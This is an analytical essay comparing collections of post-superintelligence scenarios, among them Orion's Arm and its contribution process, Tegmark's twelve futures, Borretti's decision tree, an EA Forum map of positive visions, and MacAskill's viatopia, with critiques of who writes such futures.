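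Minds in Orion's Arm come in levels, and those at each level find the ones above mysterious. Vinge thought there was one wall beyond which ordinary humans couldn't understand events, but Orion's Arm has a series of them. A person can climb to the next level only by changing radically, often with help from somebody already there. At the top, it no longer matters whether a mind started out as a human or a machine. Even the lowest level is posthuman by Bostrom's definition, since the average citizen lives about 1,500 years and is physically and mentally more capable than anyone alive today.

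The contributors write from the point of view of these ordinary citizens, so they don't have to explain what an archailect thinks. This is a clever way to handle minds greater than our own, but it also lets them leave gaps. For example, the archailects keep ordinary people around because each higher mind somehow needs a larger number of lower ones, in a way that ordinary people can't understand. Much of the setting depends on that assumption, as the Culture depends on its Minds being kind.

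Citizens live in safety and luxury, and they may leave for another archailect's territory or for the lawless Wilds. But they can never overthrow their rulers. The rulers also manipulate what citizens think, and citizens can't tell whether this manipulation happens sometimes or always.

The physical rules are strict by the standards of space opera. Nothing travels faster than light, no machine is perfectly efficient, and nobody has discovered humanoid aliens. The project does allow wormholes, which physicists haven't shown to be possible, but only archailects can build them.

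Orion's Arm's account of how its future comes about is weakest for the next hundred years or so, the period a decision-maker would most need it to cover. In the fiction, historians have only fragmentary records of that period because political turmoil and information wars destroyed the rest. The project says the real reason is that near-future events would soon look dated and start arguments about present-day politics and religion.

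### How an entry gets in, changes or comes out

Anybody can propose an entry. The procedure in Orion's Arm's *Post material* has four main steps:

1. A new author posts an outline on the project's forum. Authors who have already published an entry may skip this.
2. After members have commented, the author posts a full draft in the same thread and waits for criticism, preferably for a week.
3. The author rewrites the draft until the consensus is that it's ready.
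4. Editors finish the text and upload it, usually once a month.

Authors have to support any scientific idea with at least one good reference. If somebody questions a social idea, the author can defend it by describing a plausible chain of events that starts from what is already in the setting. Calling the idea cool or repeating it isn't enough. In the guidelines' example, editors would turn down a space war in which giant robots fight over territory with laser swords, but they would probably accept a society that votes to build the same robots for a sport.

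An author may have only three entries in development at once, because the editors are volunteers with a backlog. In 2025 they began setting aside a month a year to catch up (ProxCenBound, 2025, *2025 Announcements*).

Members revise entries continuously, unlike the climate scenarios, which a committee replaces as a set every several years. Members who want to change an old entry normally ask its author first, if the author is still active. The community once accepted machines that manipulate matter on scales far smaller than an atom, but deleted them after deciding in a discussion that they weren't plausible. The editors can't check everything at once, and they warn that entries from before about 2005 may contradict newer ones.

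Orion's Arm doesn't decide everything by consensus. In 2024 the staff stopped accepting new species of intelligent alien, because members were spending too much time on them and the project isn't mainly about aliens. A member suggested that everyone with an account should vote on additions. The reply, in Orion's Arm's *Xenosophont Moratorium*, was that such decisions are entirely up to "the Management" and that there would be no voting. The staff extended the ban into 2025 with a few exceptions, and used it to get more kinds of posthuman by encouraging members to invent very strange beings created by the descendants of life on Earth.

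They also refuse text written wholly or largely by AI, though contributors may use AI for translation and copy-editing. According to *Writing Submissions* on the Orion's Arm site, AI-written text tends to be flawed, and people in the fictional universe still do things for enjoyment even though machines could do them.

These rules suit a project meant to have depth. The founders' idea, still on the *How to Contribute* page, was that many people can imagine a more diverse future than one person can. The entries do describe a huge variety of societies, but they all have to fit into one history, in which uploading works and humans can become posthuman. A contributor who thinks uploading is impossible can't add a world without it.

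Orion's Arm has a loyal but modest audience. An update from the project (Orion's Arm, 2026) lists new fan videos and a Korean version of the site that a fan made with AI translation. No government or company seems to have used the project in a decision. But Borretti has started to use its name as shorthand for a future in which superintelligences have their own goals and mostly leave us alone, and humans and AIs live in different parts of space. This shorthand leaves out the archailects who rule most of the people in Orion's Arm and shape their thoughts.

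### Tegmark's twelve futures

Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, looks up to 10,000 years ahead at what might follow a race to build superintelligence. His futures differ in whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist and, if so, whether they are in control, safe and happy. He also asks whether anything in each future is conscious, because a galaxy of intelligent machines that feel nothing might be worthless.

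| Scenario | What happens | Superintelligence? | Are humans in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, uploads and AIs coexist under strong property rights | Yes | No |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules that most people accept | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads share everything and own nothing | No | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to stop anybody from building a rival | Yes | Partly |
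| Protector god | An AI helps so discreetly that many doubt it exists | Yes | Partly |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine an AI and use what it invents | Yes | Yes |
| Conquerors | AIs get rid of us | Yes | No humans left |
| Descendants | AIs replace us gently, and we are proud of them | Yes | No humans left |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like animals in a zoo | Yes | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans research that could lead to superintelligence | No | Yes |
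| Reversion | People give up advanced technology | No | Yes |
| Self-destruction | We kill ourselves some other way first | No | No humans left |

Tegmark's twelve futures cover a much wider range than most single authors offer, and they split Bostrom's "posthumanity" into futures that people can argue about. But each gets only a short description. A reader learns who holds power in the libertarian utopia, for example, but not how a court there would settle a dispute between a farmer and a superintelligence.

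The list also treats its futures as conditions that could last a long time. McGill (2026), in *Authorship After the Threshold*, objects that some of them would turn into others, and regards a world where AIs are only moderately more powerful than humans as a transitional stage. The enslaved god is an obvious candidate for such a change, since it lasts only as long as the confinement works.

Tegmark invited readers to say online which future they wanted. Such a survey mostly attracts people who are already interested in superintelligence, so it can't show what the public would choose.

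The list has reached some of the public anyway, in altered form. In May 2026 an American talk-show host read out twelve futures that closely resemble Tegmark's. The Blaze's *MIT's AI future scenarios range from 'Star Trek' utopia to human extinction* (2026) credits them to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Tegmark works. The host thought the first three were "pretty decent options". Several of Tegmark's futures, including *Enslaved god* and *Descendants*, had been replaced by new ones, such as a future in which people are bored. *1984* kept its name, but in this version an AI creates the surveillance state, whereas Tegmark's human rulers use surveillance to prevent superintelligence. Short names spread easily, so someone has to make sure their definitions spread with them.

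### Borretti's decision tree

*Possible Futures* (Borretti, November 2026) sorts ten outcomes with six questions. Two outcomes can follow directly from the present. In *Misuse Doom*, somebody uses AI to cause a disaster such as a pandemic. In *Butlerian Jihad*, a name taken from the novel *Dune*, people ban superintelligence. Otherwise, the first question is whether we reach superintelligence.

- If we don't, Borretti asks whether ordinary AI still automates almost all jobs. If it does, we get a *Permanent Underclass* of people without capital. If it doesn't, *Enduring Complementarity* follows, and most people are fine.
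- If we do, and the AI has its own values, he asks whether humans can survive it. The answers lead to *Classic Doom* or *Orion's Arm*.
- If we do, and we can align the AI to a set of values, a single AI (*The Singleton*) rules over everyone.
- If we do, and the AI reliably follows its operator's intentions, the result depends on how many such AIs there are. One leads to *The World State*, a few to *Power Concentration*, and many to *MAD World*.

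Unlike Tegmark's list, which shows what the futures have in common, Borretti's tree shows where they diverge, so a reader can see which disagreements matter. For example, two people who argue over whether *The World State* would be pleasant may really disagree about whether anyone can align an AI.

Dividing 100 per cent at every fork of a tree also prevents the mistake Tetlock's experts made when they gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. But the shape of the tree can introduce another mistake. If a reader with no opinions splits the odds evenly at each question, leaving aside the two outcomes that come straight from the present, *Permanent Underclass* gets ½ × ½ = 25 per cent, while *The World State* gets ½ × ½ × ½ × ⅓, or about 4 per cent. *The World State* gets less only because Borretti put more questions in front of it.

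He asks each question only on some branches, so the tree leaves out certain combinations. He asks about the number of AIs only on the branch where they obey their operators, so an AI aligned to values is always the only one. The tree therefore has no place for a civilisation like the Culture, with many well-meaning Minds. It has no obvious place for emulated workers like Hanson's either.

### Five kinds of hope

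The other 2026 map, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covers only futures that somebody wants and groups them into five clusters, which can overlap.

| Cluster | Main idea | One thing it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Everyone gets so much from cooperating that fighting isn't worth it | Defence has to be easier than attack |
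| Liberal pluralism | Many communities follow their own values, and people can leave | Somebody must enforce the right to leave |
| Waypoint futures | We avoid permanent choices until we know more | Learning more must be worth the delay |
| Cosmic bargains | Humans accept a limited share of the universe, and AIs get the rest | The AIs need a reason to keep the deal |
| Preference extrapolation | AIs work out what we would want if we knew more and thought better | We must be able to trust the working out |

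To trust a cosmic bargain with an AI, humans would need to read the AI's mind well enough to be sure it would keep its promise. But people who could do that could probably also build an AI that shared their values, so they wouldn't need the bargain.

The map separates visions that describe a destination from those that describe a process for finding one. A cosmic bargain is a destination because it fixes who gets what, while liberal pluralism is a process that could lead to almost anything. A process is safer if we don't yet know what to aim for, but it is harder for a novelist or a legislator to picture. The map leaves detailed worldbuilding to others.

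Its most important finding is that most of the visions describe a stable state but not the path to it. They skip the dangerous period in which AI is advancing quickly, the institutions don't exist yet, and who will hold power is undecided. For example, abundance may make cooperation attractive once it arrives, but everyone who expects abundance has a reason to grab a good position beforehand. *Plan A* is unusual in spending most of its length on this period, while Orion's Arm mostly describes what comes after it.

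Preferences among the clusters depend partly on facts about the world, so new evidence could settle some arguments about which future to want. For example, someone who thinks attack will be easier than defence may reluctantly prefer a single ruler, because independent communities couldn't protect themselves.

### What company leaders promise

The map sharply criticizes the position of the heads of AI companies, which it calls the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus, on three grounds. Abundance can't give everybody high status, because status is relative. An AI that cures cancer is unlikely to leave the rest of life unchanged. Somebody would also still have to decide who governs.

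The fullest example is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 시대는 유토피아인가 디스토피아인가* ("Is the age of AGI a utopia or a dystopia?"), summarises Amodei's hopes for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. They include defeating most infectious diseases and cancers, ending most poverty, strengthening democracy and doubling the human lifespan. Amodei discusses politics, so the criticism isn't entirely fair to him. He also promises more than the usual medical advances. People who stayed healthy to 150 would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition, and a society full of them would have to rethink careers, inheritance and marriage.

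In October 2026 Musk went much further, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us. The post had more than five million views within days.

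This is close to Tegmark's *Descendants*. The 2026 map leaves out visions in which humanity hands the future to its AI successors, because people disagree so strongly about whether they are positive at all. That is understandable for a survey of hopes, but readers who rely on the map won't find a future that one of the most powerful people in the industry seems to welcome.

In *Positive visions for AI*, Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder noticed in 2024 that hopes for AI had "paradoxically shrunk" as the technology came closer. Early enthusiasts talked about colonising the universe. Musk is an exception, and his example perhaps shows that larger visions aren't always more reassuring.

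### Viatopia, or naming a place on the way

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* MacAskill argues that we should aim for viatopia rather than choose a final destination. Viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is likely to go on to something close to the best possible future. We can aim for it even if nobody can describe that future yet, much as lost hikers can head for higher ground and look around when they don't know where they should be going.

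He contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but most past ideals look dreadful to later generations, and ours probably will too. Protopians fix the most urgent problem and then the next. MacAskill thinks this approach fails when many huge problems arrive together, because people then have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down for safety.

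MacAskill bases his account of what a viatopia contains on the philosopher John Rawls's list of goods that a rational person would want whatever else they wanted, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might similarly want wealth, knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars, whatever goals it later chose. MacAskill adds conditions for choosing well, such as keeping options open and having debates that better arguments tend to win.

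A footnote defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching 90, and otherwise nothing, scores 54 and qualifies, while one certain to reach 40 does not. If extinction counts as zero, a society with an even chance of the best feasible outcome or extinction scores 50 and also qualifies. MacAskill clearly doesn't want that, because he lists low risk among the goods. For people who don't think value can be measured this way, he suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of a terrible one. That definition would exclude the society with an even chance of extinction, and it seems better for everyone.

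People who disagree about the destination might still agree on a waypoint, which is the argument for naming one. One reader doubts they would, because humanity has never managed to have such a discussion. The 2026 map raises a harder problem, which is that somebody may have to settle who governs the world and who may build AI before a society is safe enough to think for a long time. Those are some of the permanent decisions that the thinking was meant to inform.

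Viatopia also has little depth. MacAskill says his list is provisional and leaves the concrete picture to later essays. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, keeps the older word "utopia" and argues that we need visions of it because avoiding an apocalypse isn't enough. But Cave wants a pragmatic, humble utopianism that learns from the disasters of the twentieth century, which is fairly close to MacAskill's position.

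### Who does the choosing

Cave is a Cambridge academic, but the essay appeared on the website of Google DeepMind's institute. Such ties worry people who think a few companies and their admirers are deciding everyone's future. The science journalist Adam Becker makes this case in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that technology billionaires, and the thinkers they fund or read, present superintelligence, space colonies and eternal life as humanity's destiny. He thinks much of this is scientifically implausible and gives powerful people an excuse to neglect present problems.

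These are separate complaints. A physically impossible future can be ruled out no matter who thought of it, and rich admirers don't make a possible one bad. The main ideas are also much older than the companies. Bernal proposed space colonies and rebuilt bodies in 1929, and Banks imagined his machine-run utopia as a socialist one. The complaint about authorship is stronger against a collection, because an editor who knows only one circle of writers won't notice which futures are missing.

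The 2026 map acknowledges that its sources come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist movement and analytic philosophy, and it calls for visions from religious thought and non-Western philosophy. It also acknowledges that most of its futures treat AIs as tools or threats, with little about what the AIs themselves might be owed. Fernando and colleagues found four kinds of ideal society (Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious), and the map covers almost only the Futurist kind. Tegmark's *Reversion* might please a Primitivist, but none of these short collections has an entry focused on a religious community that uses advanced technology on its own terms.

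Translation alone won't fix this. Lee writes in Korean for Korean readers, but the two utopias come from Amodei and the AI Futures Project, and the two dystopias already circulate in English. Lee does add a distinct emphasis, that the same AGI could bring abundance to a country with a public wealth fund like Norway's and misery to a country without one.

Futures can also fail to appeal to people who had no part in writing them. The journalist Kelsey Piper says, roughly, that in the world futurists describe, the economy grows a hundredfold or more, yet most people have little to look forward to. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania is annoyed by her essay.

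Orion's Arm is the most open of these collections to new contributors, though it mostly attracts people who are optimistic about technology. Its authors develop entries in forum threads, so a newcomer can read the objections as well as the finished article. Tegmark's readers can't see whether he considered futures beyond his twelve, or why he left them out. Other editors of posthuman scenarios could make their reasoning visible too by publishing the scenarios they reject with a sentence of explanation each, as the Centre for Future Generations did when it explained why it had left out harmless open AI models. Outside critics could then dispute specific omissions.
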